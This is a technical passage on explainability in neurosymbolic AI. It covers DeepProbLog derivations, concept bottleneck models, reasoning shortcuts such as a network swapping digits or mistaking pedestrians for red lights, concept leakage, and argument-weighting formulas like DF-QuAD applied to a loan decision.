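A user can see from this that the sum is 5 mainly because A is probably a 2 and B is probably a 3. That derivation supplies 0.72 of the 0.74 probability, or about 97%. She can check both readings by looking at the images. If she sees that B is a 2, she can set the probability of that reading to 1 and run the program again. The sum is then 4 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. If she instead corrects A to a 3, the sum becomes 6 with probability 0.8. Neither correction requires retraining the network.

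Sometimes no single derivation accounts for most of an answer's probability. Suppose image A is a 2 with probability 0.6 or a 3 with probability 0.4, and image B is a 3 with probability 0.6 or a 4 with probability 0.4. The most likely reading of the two images is 2 and 3, with probability 0.36. But the most likely sum is 6, with probability 0.48, because 2 + 4 and 3 + 3 contribute 0.24 each. A user who saw only the most likely digits next to the answer would think the program had added them incorrectly, so an accurate explanation has to include both derivations.

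The figure of 0.74 has a clearer meaning than MYCIN's certainty factors, but it depends on a similar assumption. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.8 treats the two readings as independent, which may be wrong if the same person wrote both digits and her 2s look like 3s. With the same probabilities for each image, the chance that the sum is 5 could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, depending on how often the two errors occur together. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, stress that independence is the designer's choice. A DeepProbLog program can express dependence, for example by adding the writer's style as a shared cause. The network's probabilities must also be accurate. If it gives 0.9 to readings that are correct only 70% of the time, the logic program will carry that overconfidence into the probability of the sum.

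The derivation is faithful because the program computed the answer from it. However, as Marra and colleagues point out, it doesn't explain how the network produced the symbols. It includes the network's reading that B is probably a 3, but not the curves in the image that led to this reading. They also note that engineers sometimes use rules only during training, by penalizing a network whose outputs break them. The finished network may then obey the rules most of the time, but it produces no derivation to show the user.

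### Training on the sums alone

The individual digits don't need labels. If a training pair has the label 5, the program calculates how fast the probability of 5 would rise as each reading became more probable. With the original figures, the rate is 0.2 for "A is 3" and 0.8 for "A is 2", because B is a 3 with probability 0.8. Training passes these rates back to the network and adjusts its weights, mostly in favour of reading A as a 2.

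Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, compared this with an ordinary network that classified each pair of images directly. The table gives the share of correct sums on new pairs:

| Training pairs | DeepProbLog | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| 3,000 | 92.2% | 78.3% |
| 300 | 67.2% | 23.6% |

DeepProbLog's advantage grows as data becomes scarcer, because its network has to learn only ten digits, while the other network has to learn the sums of a hundred digit combinations. But with 300 pairs, DeepProbLog's accuracy varied by about 25 percentage points in either direction.

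The logic program also makes the network reusable. With a small change to the rules and no further training, the same network added two-digit numbers correctly 93.4% of the time. This was not significantly different from the 95.2% that DeepProbLog reached after training on 15,000 such sums. An ordinary network trained on the same sums reached 60.9% accuracy.

In another experiment, Manhaeve and colleagues replaced 80% of the training labels with random numbers. They added a rule to the program that a label might be random, and the program learned how often this happened. It estimated the share at 80.3% and got 73.2% of new sums right, compared with 46.4% without the rule and 8.8% for the ordinary network. A person can read and question that rule, which would be much harder if the tolerance for noise were spread across a network's weights.

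A network can get the sums right and still misread the digits. When the sum was itself an image, the network could satisfy the rule by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

### Concepts first, then a classifier

People can't always write down the rule that leads from symbols to an answer. Radiologists grade knee arthritis by looking for signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, but a grade is harder to define than a sum. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained a second model to do this step. A concept is a human-named intermediate property, such as "bone spur present". A concept bottleneck model uses one network to predict the concepts from the image and a smaller model to predict the answer from the concepts alone. Training requires images labelled with both the concepts and the answer, but the trained model needs only the image.

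There are three ways to train the two parts:

- Independently: the second part learns from the true concepts.
- Sequentially: the second part learns from the concepts that the first part predicts, including its mistakes.
- Jointly: both parts learn together, and a weight sets how much accuracy on the concepts counts compared with accuracy on the answer.

On about 36,000 knee x-rays with ten concepts, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 for the sequential and joint models and 0.441 for a standard network, on a scale from 0 to 3. The other task was to identify 200 bird species from photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. The standard network misclassified 17.5% of photographs, the joint model 19.9%, and the other two bottleneck models about 24%.

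A radiologist can correct a concept the way a DeepProbLog user corrects a digit. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Replacing two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. They suggest that a radiologist and a model together might do better than either alone, but say that confirming this would take careful studies with people.

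Changing a concept also produces an explanation, such as "if the model had not found the joint space too narrow, it would not have predicted severe arthritis". This explanation describes the model's behavior and may not hold for the knee itself. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. The model can use swelling to predict the grade, but reducing the swelling would not cure the patient.

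The explanation is also less complete than a derivation. In the x-ray experiments, a small three-layer neural network turned the concepts into a grade. A radiologist can change each concept and see how the grade responds, but she has no rule to read. Replacing this network with a weighted sum would give her one. The weighted sum predicted the grade about as well, but corrections improved its results less, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

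Concept labels can make the first part look better grounded than it is. In the bird experiments, the researchers used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same concepts, even if a photograph did not show the wing. The models then predicted about 97% of the concepts correctly. But a network could achieve this by recognizing the species first and filling in its usual attributes, which would reverse the intended order of reasoning.

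Joint training adds another risk, because the first part can adjust its concept values to improve the final answer. When Koh and colleagues gave the concepts too little weight in training, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error, evidently because the numbers labelled "bone spur" had come to represent something else. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu examined which parts of the input influenced each concept and found nothing semantically meaningful. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that training requires each concept to be predictable from its part of the network's internal representation, but doesn't prevent that part from containing other information. The paper's alternative, Minimal CBMs, also requires the concept to predict its part of the representation.

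Even an imperfect bottleneck may reduce errors when conditions change. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the models were less likely to associate it with one.

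### Networks that learn rules over concepts

A network that learns a rule is a middle ground between a fixed rule and an unreadable classifier. *Logic Explained Networks* (2021) introduced networks whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1, so people can treat them as degrees of truth. Every input must be a concept described in terms people can understand. The concepts can come from another network. *PyTorch, Explain! A Python library for Logic Explained Networks* (2021) explains that they can also come from ordinary measurements rescaled to between 0 and 1.

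*Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks* (2023) applies the method to tissue images and describes how to obtain a rule. The program rounds each concept to true or false, feeds the rounded values to the network, and records the outputs in a truth table, which defines a logical formula for each class. The explanation for one image is the combination of concepts present or absent in it.

Rounding can make the rule wrong. Suppose a driving network multiplies its values for "red light" and "pedestrian present" by 0.6 each, adds the results, and stops the car if the total exceeds 0.5. The truth table gives the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". In fog, both concepts come out at 0.45. The total is 0.54, so the car sensibly stops, but the rule cannot justify stopping because both concepts round to false.

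In *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by using the rule itself to compute the answer. Their Deep Concept Reasoner also addresses the accuracy lost when a model describes each concept with a single truth value, which holds little information. Many concept-based models instead describe each concept with an embedding, a list of numbers that have no meaning individually. The Deep Concept Reasoner uses embeddings only to write a rule, then applies the rule to the truth values.

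In the paper's example, the class is "banana" and the concepts are "soft", "round" and "yellow". For each concept, one small network decides whether it is relevant, and another decides whether the rule should require it or its opposite. If "soft" is irrelevant, "round" counts against and "yellow" counts in favour, the rule is

banana if not round and yellow

The program replaces "not" with subtraction from 1 and "and" with the smaller of two values. For a fruit that is round to degree 0.2 and yellow to degree 0.9, the result is

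min(1 − 0.2, 0.9) = 0.8

To find out what would change the prediction, the program reverses the truth value of the most relevant concept, then the next, until the prediction changes. For a clear case of a banana, reversing either "round" or "yellow" is enough.

Barbiero and colleagues report up to 25% better accuracy than earlier interpretable concept-based models on difficult test problems. They also tested the quality of the system's rules on problems with known rules, including digit addition, and report that it recovered matching rules even when training included no concept labels.

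However, the networks generate a new rule for each case. A bank that used such a system might refuse one applicant for low income and two defaults, and another for low income alone. Both refusal letters could accurately state the rule applied in the final step, but the reason the rules differed would lie in the networks that generated them. Barbiero and colleagues summarize the system by joining all the rules from the training cases with "or". A regulator could use this summary to spot the inconsistency, but not to explain it.

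Rules over concepts can also leave out information that an accurate prediction needs. *CLMN* (2025) builds similar rules for language models, using one network for the direction of a concept's influence and another for its relevance. According to the paper, a classifier that used only these rules would probably perform badly because it wouldn't make full use of the text's other features. If an engineer adds those features back, the rules no longer fully determine the answer.

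### From the answer back to the pixels

An explanation of a sum or a diagnosis still has to account for the symbols themselves. In *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024) do this with sufficient reasons, which are minimal sets of facts that guarantee an output. They first find the symbols sufficient for the answer, then the pixels sufficient for each of those symbols.

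One of their examples compares two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, and asks whether the first is greater. Each number has three digits, so there are six images. If the digits are a, b, c and x, y, z, the rule is

4a + 2b + c > 4x + 2y + z

The answer is no, and the solver finds that a = 0 and x = 1 are sufficient for it, because the first number is then at most 3 and the second at least 4, whatever the other digits are. The other four images therefore need no explanation. For the images of a and x, a program that verifies neural networks finds a set of pixels that guarantees each reading. Together, these pixels are a sufficient reason for the whole system's answer, and none of them can be left out.

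A harder example uses a picture of a five-by-five Pacman grid. A network classifies each cell as empty, player, flag or ghost, and a logic program finds the length of the shortest path from the player to the flag that avoids the ghosts. To explain why the path is so long, the solver keeps the positions of the player and the flag and removes any ghost that doesn't affect the path's length. On average, four or five of the 25 cells remain.

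The systems were written in Scallop, a language similar to DeepProbLog, and were more accurate than purely neural networks. They found the correct path length in every test, compared with 89.2% for a neural network. When the task was to recognize a pattern in a string of ten binary digits, they were right 99.8% of the time, against 96.7%. Paul and colleagues then compared several ways of explaining the answers. The table shows the average share of pixels in an explanation and the average time needed to compute it:

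| Method | Ten binary digits | Pacman |
|---|---|---|
| Two stages, pixels proved sufficient for any change to the rest | 18% in 2 min 42 s | 16% in 8 min 13 s |
| Two stages, pixels proved sufficient for limited changes | 9% in 2 min 18 s | 10% in 10 min 4 s |
| Two stages, pixels chosen by SHAP | 20% in 1 s | 17% in 1 s |
| SHAP applied to the whole neurosymbolic system | 6% in 25 min 53 s | 5% in 20 h 45 min |
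| SHAP applied to a purely neural network | 57% in 10 s | 70% in 5 min 14 s |

SHAP gave the smallest explanations when applied to the whole neurosymbolic system, but it scattered the pixels over every cell or digit, and Paul and colleagues found the results meaningless. Size alone is therefore a poor measure of quality. The two-stage method is more useful mainly because it identifies the few symbols the user should look at. A user with little time can keep that benefit and use SHAP for the pixels, but loses the guarantee for that stage.

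The tests could not compare formal explanations of the two kinds of system because the purely neural networks were too large for the verifier. The neurosymbolic systems could use much smaller networks. The digit network had two layers of ten units and only had to distinguish 0 from 1. Recognizing pedestrians would require a far larger network, which might also be too large for the verifier.

The method also requires a separate input for each symbol. Scanned digits meet this condition, but a road photograph does not, because the same pixels may affect both "pedestrian present" and "red light". The definition assumes that the network passes on one definite symbol per image. It therefore does not cover an answer like the 6 above, which came from adding up the probabilities of two derivations and did not follow from the most likely digits.

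### The cost of adding up every derivation

Weighted model counting is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. Two ten-digit numbers, for example, have 10²⁰ possible readings.

The structure of a problem can make the calculation much easier. For example, a program can add the two numbers column by column, passing on only the probability of a carry. Each column has 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, so ten columns need about 2,000 products. A good circuit exploits this kind of structure. Evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its size, but for some formulas the circuit grows exponentially.

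In the 2019 experiments, preparing a circuit took longer than using it. For the sum of two digits, preparation took 0.01 seconds on average, and running the network and the circuit took 0.002 seconds. For a simplified poker game, the times were 1.3 and 0.05 seconds. Manhaeve and colleagues saved time by using the same circuit for all pairs of digits with the same sum, so 19 circuits were enough for the whole training set.

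*Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2026) says that Scallop can save time by keeping only the most probable derivations, whereas ProbLog has to search exhaustively. Keeping fewer derivations also makes explanations shorter, but it can change the answer. In the earlier example, where 6 was the most likely sum, keeping one derivation for each sum would leave 0.36 for 5 and 0.24 for 6, so the program would answer 5.

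Another approach stops early but calculates how large the error could be. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) shows how DeepProbLog can use a logic oracle, a procedure that checks whether the symbols fixed so far already settle the query. Marra and colleagues describe a 2026 method, DPNL, that uses an oracle to search possible readings without first building the full formula. For a sum of 5, such a search can discard every case where A is a 7 without looking at B. A variant, ApproxDPNL, stops once its upper and lower limits on the probability are close enough. In the original addition example, 2 + 3 alone contributes 0.72. No other sum can exceed 0.28, so the program could answer 5 after one derivation.

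Other recent work reviewed by Marra and colleagues speeds up the calculation or replaces part of it. KLay (2025) rearranges circuits so that graphics processors can evaluate many parts at once, but it does not make the circuits smaller. EM-NeSy (2026) uses the inferred probabilities of the symbols as training targets for the network, so engineers can replace an exact method with an approximate one during training. A-NeSI (2023) trains another neural network to predict the result of the probabilistic calculation.

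Marra and colleagues argue that approximations that take little computation are often good enough for training, while certifying a particular output may take much more. The same approach would suit justifications. A bank could train its system with rough estimates and compute the exact derivation only when an applicant disputes a refusal. If the system used an approximation to make the original decision, the bank would also need to check that the exact calculation gives the same answer. Otherwise, the derivation would justify a decision the system did not make.

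## Correct derivations from misunderstood symbols, from 2021

A logic program can correctly derive an answer from symbols that do not mean what their names suggest. This happens easily when engineers train a neurosymbolic system on answers alone, because the training rewards any symbols that lead to the right answer under the rules, without checking whether they match what is in the image.

### A network that swaps 0 and 1

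The smallest example uses two images, each of a handwritten 0 or 1. If the digits are c₁ and c₂, the label is c₁ XOR c₂, which is 1 when the digits differ and 0 when they match. As Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, point out, a network can read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 and still get every label right:

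| True digits | Digits the network reports | Correct label | Label from the reported digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the system's derivation is "the first digit is 1, the second is 0, they differ, so the label is 1". The conclusion follows, but both premises are false. More training images would not expose the mistake, because the table already covers every combination.

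*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) introduced the term "reasoning shortcut" for solutions of this kind. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known example, in which a self-driving car has to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. If its network reports pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops whenever it should, and its stop-or-go labels are all correct.

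An engineer then puts the same network in an ambulance and adds a rule that the ambulance may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. When someone steps into the road, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian, and the logic program correctly derives from this that the ambulance may drive on.

Marra and colleagues describe this as a failure of shared meaning. If the network and the person who wrote the rules attach incompatible meanings to the symbols, a guarantee about the rules will not cover what that person intended. The ambulance provably stops whenever the symbol "pedestrian" is true, but it may not stop for someone in the road if the network fails to mark that person as a pedestrian.

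### How many wrong readings fit the labels

Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training labels as well as any other but does not match the true concepts. To count the shortcuts, they assume that each image has one correct set of concepts and that each set of concepts leads to one label. Let g be a combination of true concepts, α(g) the combination that the network reports for it, and β the rules that turn concepts into a label. The network's reading fits the labels if

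β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

The correct reading, α(g) = g, always passes this test. Every other reading that passes is a shortcut.

If the training data contain every combination and the network reads the whole input at once, it can map each combination to any combination with the same label. When n combinations share a label, there are nⁿ ways to do this, and multiplying over the labels gives the total. In the XOR example, two combinations lead to each label, so 2² × 2² = 16 readings fit, and 15 of them are shortcuts. With three digits, the total is 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536. The researchers also applied the formula to BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images with 21 concepts. For the decisions to go forward or stop, the formula gives 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰, which has about 690 digits.

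Four conditions determine which shortcuts are possible: the rules, the combinations in the training data, the training objective, and the design of the network. The design can matter a great deal. If the same network reads each digit separately, it must read a given digit the same way in both positions. Only two readings then fit the XOR labels, the correct one and the inverted one. For the sum of two digits, only the correct reading fits. For example, a pair of 3s must add up to 6, so the network has to read each one as 3.

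Marconato and colleagues tested this on digit addition with every pair of digits in the training data. Among runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly, 83% to 100% took a shortcut when the network read both images together, depending on the type of system. None did when the network read each digit separately, as DeepProbLog normally does.

This protection fails if the training data leave out too many pairs. In a harder version of the task, the network trains on only 16 of the 100 pairs, such as 4 + 8 and 3 + 9, none of which combines an even digit with an odd one. It can then misread every digit, swapping 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9, and still get every training sum right. For example, it reads 4 + 8 as 9 + 3 and 3 + 9 as 8 + 4, which both make 12.

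An engineer can look for such problems before training. Rsbench, a benchmark suite by Bortolotti and colleagues, includes a program that writes the test above as a logical formula and uses a solver to count its solutions. The count includes the correct reading, so a count above 1 means there is a shortcut. The program counts a narrower class of readings than the formula for XOR does. For the XOR of three digits, it found 24 readings when the training data covered every combination and 192 when it contained only one example.

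### Accurate labels, inaccurate concepts

Experiments confirm that trained systems take these shortcuts. The table gives results for DeepProbLog, trained without concept labels. The F1 score combines the share of the model's reports of a class that are correct with the share of true cases of that class that the model finds. A perfect score is 100%.

| Task | Experiment by | F1 for labels | F1 for concepts |
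|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | Marconato and colleagues | 85.1% | 0.1% |
| Dashcam images | Marconato and colleagues | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | Bortolotti and colleagues | 94% | 6% |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | Bortolotti and colleagues | 87% | 25% |
| Simulated traffic scenes | Bortolotti and colleagues | 80% | 49% |

Two other methods that Marconato and colleagues tested on the first task had the same problem as DeepProbLog. Logic Tensor Networks, which use degrees of truth, and networks penalized during training for breaking the rules both scored at least 98% on the labels but at most 0.3% on the digits. The shortcuts come from the rules and the data, so changing the method of reasoning does not remove them.

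Rsbench also includes the ambulance test, whose simulated scenes contain the same concepts as before but follow different traffic rules. On these scenes, DeepProbLog's score for driving decisions fell from 80% to 62%, and Logic Tensor Networks' score fell from 82% to 72%. One of the main attractions of a separate logic program is that its rules can be replaced without retraining, but this works only if the symbols are right.

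### Extra information in the concept scores

Concept leakage is a different fault that can occur even if the network identifies every concept correctly. The first part of a concept bottleneck model usually passes on a score between 0 and 1 for each concept. The exact score can carry information that the concept's name does not cover.

Suppose a driving model scores "pedestrian present" at 0.99 on a dry road and 0.91 on a wet one. Both scores correctly count as "yes", but the classifier that sets the car's speed can use the difference between them to slow down more in the wet. The explanation that the car slowed for a pedestrian is then true but incomplete, because it leaves out the rain. Leakage of this kind differs from a reasoning shortcut, which makes the stated reason false.

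*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) demonstrated the problem and traced it to the flexibility of these "soft" scores. Its experiments included models trained to keep the scores for different concepts uncorrelated. A single score could still encode several concepts, and the scores could still depend on one another, because zero correlation rules out only straight-line relationships.

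*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) includes two datasets whose concepts, by design, reveal nothing about the label, so a model that used only the concepts would be right about half the time. With soft scores, the model was highly accurate. When the researchers rounded each score to yes or no, accuracy fell to near 0.5, so the extra accuracy must have come from leakage.

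Rounding also discards the network's uncertainty. The method in the 2022 paper keeps some of it by running the network repeatedly with randomly chosen units switched off, rounding the concepts in each run, and averaging over the runs. Averaging the soft scores instead let information leak again. According to the 2021 paper, even yes-or-no concepts may leak information. With enough of them, for example, a network could pass on information through the pattern of its mistakes.

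Leakage is easy to miss because it need not lower accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures it by training two simple classifiers to predict the label, one from the true concepts and one from the predicted concepts. If the second does better, the predicted concepts must contain information about the label that the true ones do not.

### What each remedy costs

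The XOR example shows how far the main remedies for reasoning shortcuts can go in principle. The figures below apply the counting rules of Marconato and colleagues to a network that reads both images together:

| What training requires | Readings that still fit |
|---|---|
| Correct XOR labels | 16 |
| Also a correct answer to c₁ AND c₂ | 4 |
| Also enough information to redraw the images | 4 |
| Also correct digits for one combination per label | 4 |
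| Redrawing and correct digits together | 1 |

Concept labels are the most direct remedy. If people label every concept in every combination, only the correct reading fits, but this takes a lot of work and the labels must be accurate. On the dashcam images, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4% to 60.5% but lowered its score for driving decisions from 71.4% to 68.2%. They failed for left turns because the relevant concepts were wrongly labeled as absent in many images.

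A few labels may be enough in theory but not in practice. In the task with even and odd digits, labelling only the 4s and 9s leaves just one reading of the digits that fits, but DeepProbLog's concept score stayed at 0.1%. Adding a penalty that encourages the network to use all ten digits raised the score to 88%, and also adding reconstruction, described below, raised it to 96.2%. With the same combination, the networks trained with a penalty for breaking the rules reached only 47.2%.

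Training on several tasks can work very well. In one experiment, the network was trained on only three sums: 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3. It could get them all right by reading 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4, and DeepProbLog's concept score was 0%. Multiplication rules this reading out, because 0 × 2 is 0 but the misread digits give 1 × 1. When the network had to predict both the sum and the product, its concept score rose to 99.8%. This requires a second set of answers that depends on the same concepts, which a bank with only past loan decisions may not have.

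Reconstruction requires a second network to redraw the image from the concepts and a separate description of its style. This stops the first network from giving two different digits the same name, because the second would not have enough information to draw the right one. But if the first network consistently swaps 0 and 1, no information is lost and the second can still redraw the image. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries such as exchanging 1 and 2 when the only rule is that two digits add up to 3. In the task with even and odd digits, reconstruction alone did not improve the concepts, and it lowered DeepProbLog's label score from 85.1% to 79.8%.

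### Admitting that a symbol is ambiguous

*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that labels alone cannot, in general, identify the correct concepts. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) therefore propose a method with a more modest goal in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*. BEARS leaves the shortcuts in place but makes the system less confident about the concepts they affect.

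BEARS trains several networks in turn and averages their concept predictions. Each network has to predict the correct labels while predicting different concepts from the networks before it. In the driving example, one network might classify both pedestrians and red lights as "red light", and another might classify both as "pedestrian". The average is 50% for each concept, so the user can see that neither is reliable. Both networks identify green lights correctly, so confidence in "green light" stays high.

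A single DeepProbLog network that predicts each concept independently cannot represent this doubt. If it gave "red light" and "pedestrian" 0.5 each, the probability of at least one, and therefore of "stop", would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, when it should be 1. Training therefore pushes the network to choose one concept, right or wrong. BEARS avoids this because each of its networks predicts "stop" with high confidence. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) describes a 2025 method, NeSy-DM, which instead uses a single model that can represent dependence between concepts.

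The researchers measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a system is and how often it is right. BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's calibration error for concepts from 69% to 37% on a digit task with missing pairs. On dashcam images, the error fell from 75% to 14% for the concepts that decide between going forward and stopping, but only from 84% to 58% for all concepts together. Even with BEARS, users should not assume that a system's confidence matches its accuracy.

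Training time grows in proportion to the number of networks, and the experiments used 5 to 10. On the digit task, the calibration error for DeepProbLog's labels also rose from 2% to 9%. However, BEARS can help people choose which concepts to label. On a task with coloured shapes, 50 labels chosen this way raised concept accuracy above 90%, while labels chosen at random or by a single network's uncertainty left it at about 75%.

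### Concepts named by other models

Marra and colleagues describe concept bottleneck models that avoid hand-labelling images by using pretrained language models and vision-language models, which link images with text, to propose concepts and attach their names to parts of a network. The new model may inherit the pretrained models' mistakes about what a word refers to. According to the 2025 leakage study, even accurate concepts may carry information beyond what their names describe.

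Bortolotti and colleagues tested classifiers built on the image representations of CLIP, a vision-language model. On the task with coloured shapes, they scored 99% for labels and 32% for concepts. The result shows that a strong pretrained model can produce excellent answers without yielding usable reasons. It is weak evidence about CLIP's ability to name things, because the researchers extracted the concepts afterwards with another method, TCAV, which can add its own errors.

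Other work from 2026 tries to fix the meaning of symbols with less effort. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses a single labelled example of each concept to choose between readings that fit the labels equally well. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) tie each output of the network to exactly one logical statement. On variants of the digit tasks, they report significantly fewer shortcuts than with earlier methods that pass on soft probabilities. *Soft Ontology Priors* needs no concept labels and instead uses an ontology to make some combinations of concepts more likely than others. The method can separate two concepts only if the ontology treats them differently.

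### Checks before trusting a derivation

Someone given the derivation "red light, therefore stop" can check the road for a red light. To rely on the system when nobody is checking, a developer has to compare its symbols with human-labelled images, one concept at a time. The most useful images contain only one of the concepts that usually lead to the same decision, such as a pedestrian but no red light. If the network correctly identifies the pedestrian in all of 300 such images chosen at random, its error rate on similar images is probably below 1%. A high score for driving decisions would not support that conclusion.

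The developer also needs to know whether the last step uses yes-or-no symbols or soft scores. With soft scores, the derivation may omit information that affected the answer, so a leakage test should come first. The symbols need another check whenever rules are added, because new rules may make a harmless confusion dangerous, as they did in the ambulance.

A loan applicant can check a claim of "two recent defaults" against her own records, but she cannot count shortcuts or test for leakage. The bank would have to do both and include the error rate for each concept in its letters.

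## Weighing reasons for and against a conclusion, from 2016

A correct derivation can leave out the reasons against its conclusion. The loan applicant has a stable job, which is a reason to grant the loan, and two recent defaults, which are a reason to refuse it. A proof of the refusal includes the defaults but not the job, so she cannot tell whether her job counted or how much.

Ordinary logic is also poorly suited to rules that have exceptions. *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning* (Kakas and Michael, 2020) illustrates this with a bag of beans. Every bean drawn has been white, so a learning program adopts the rule that all beans in the bag are white. Then someone draws a black one, which contradicts the rule. The paper proposes treating each learned rule as an argument that a stronger argument can defeat. If the program also learns that small beans from the bag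 are black, that rule defeats the general one for a small bean because it is more specific. If it then learns that wrinkled beans are green, neither specific rule defeats the other for a small, wrinkled bean, so the program can only report both predictions with their reasons.

A bank has to decide one way or the other. One way to settle such cases is to give each reason a number.

### Starting strengths, attacks and supports

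A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework is a graph whose nodes are arguments. It is called bipolar because it has two kinds of link, support and attack. Each argument has a starting strength, or base score, between 0 and 1, which represents how convincing it is before anyone considers the others. A formula then computes a final strength for each argument, starting with those that no other argument supports or attacks and following the links from there.

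Antonio Rago, Francesca Toni and colleagues published a formula called DF-QuAD in 2016, and many later systems use it. It first pools the strengths of all the supporters, v₁ to vₙ:

pooled strength = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

It pools the attackers in the same way, and an empty group counts as 0. If v₀ is the argument's starting strength, s the pooled support and a the pooled attack, then

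if s ≥ a: final strength = v₀ + (1 − v₀)(s − a)

if a > s: final strength = v₀ − v₀(a − s)

Suppose the claim "the bank should grant this loan" starts at 0.5. The stable job supports it with a strength of 0.8, and the defaults attack it with 0.6. The final strength is

0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6

If the bank grants loans when the claim's strength is above 0.5, the applicant gets hers. She can also answer the attack by arguing that one of the defaults was the bank's own mistake. If this argument has a strength of 0.5, it lowers the attack's strength from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises the claim's to 0.75.

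The pooling step is MYCIN's rule for combining certainty factors. For two supporters, *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) writes it as v₁ + v₂ − v₁v₂, which is equivalent to MYCIN's X + Y(1 − X). It therefore also counts the same evidence more than once when reasons overlap. If the bank lists the defaults twice in different words, the pooled attack rises from 0.6 to 0.84, the claim falls to 0.48, and the applicant loses the loan even though the bank has learned nothing new about her.

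DF-QuAD pools the reasons for and against a claim separately and then subtracts one total from the other, as MYCIN did until about 1977. A single strong attacker can therefore cancel most of the effect of many supporters. If one supporter and one attacker both have a strength of 1, the claim stays at its starting strength whatever the other arguments are.

Other formulas avoid this but can reach a different verdict. The quadratic energy model adds up the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers' to get a total E. It then moves the claim towards 1, or towards 0 if E is negative, by E²/(1 + E²) of the remaining distance. Take a claim that starts at 0.5, with two supporters at 0.6 each and one attacker at 0.9:

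- DF-QuAD pools the supporters to 0.84, which is less than 0.9, so the claim falls to 0.47.
- The quadratic energy model gets a total of 0.3, so the claim rises to 0.54.

The bank would refuse the loan under one formula and grant it under the other, even though the reasons and their strengths are the same. The verdict depends on the formula as well as the reasons, so the bank has to defend its choice of formula too.

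### Reasons with names

A link in an argument graph shows that one argument supports another, but not how. Justification logic includes the reason in the formula. The expression t : P means that t is a reason for P. Reasons can be combined. If s is a reason for "if P then Q", and t is a reason for P, then s · t is a reason for Q. In the loan case, t could be the credit record, which shows two defaults, and s the policy of refusing people with two defaults. The refusal then carries the label s · t, the policy applied to the record. If the record turns out to be wrong, the labels show which conclusions depended on it.

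In its basic form, this logic cannot weigh a reason for granting the loan against a reason for refusing it. *A Logic of Weighted Reasons for Explainable Inference in AI* (Pandzic and Graff, 2024) proposes two methods for weighting default reasons, which are reasons that hold unless something overrides them.

One method starts from extensions, which are consistent sets of reasons and their conclusions, made as large as possible. Suppose the applicant's job and savings favour granting the loan and her defaults favour refusing it. One extension can then contain the job and savings and another the defaults, but none can contain all three, because their conclusions conflict. The method derives the reasons' values from how these extensions form. The other method applies all three reasons at once and compares those for and against directly, which is closer to what DF-QuAD does.

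Pandzic and Graff present the two methods as foundations for a neurosymbolic system that reasons with weights. Their work is theoretical, so it is not evidence that such a system would predict well or that people would understand its reasons.

### A neural network as an argument graph

The arithmetic of an argument graph resembles that of a neural network, where each unit also adds up positive and negative influences. Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, showed that for one class of networks the two are the same. These are feed-forward networks, in which values pass in one direction from layer to layer, and each unit uses the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) to turn its sum z into a number between 0 and 1. The translation works as follows:

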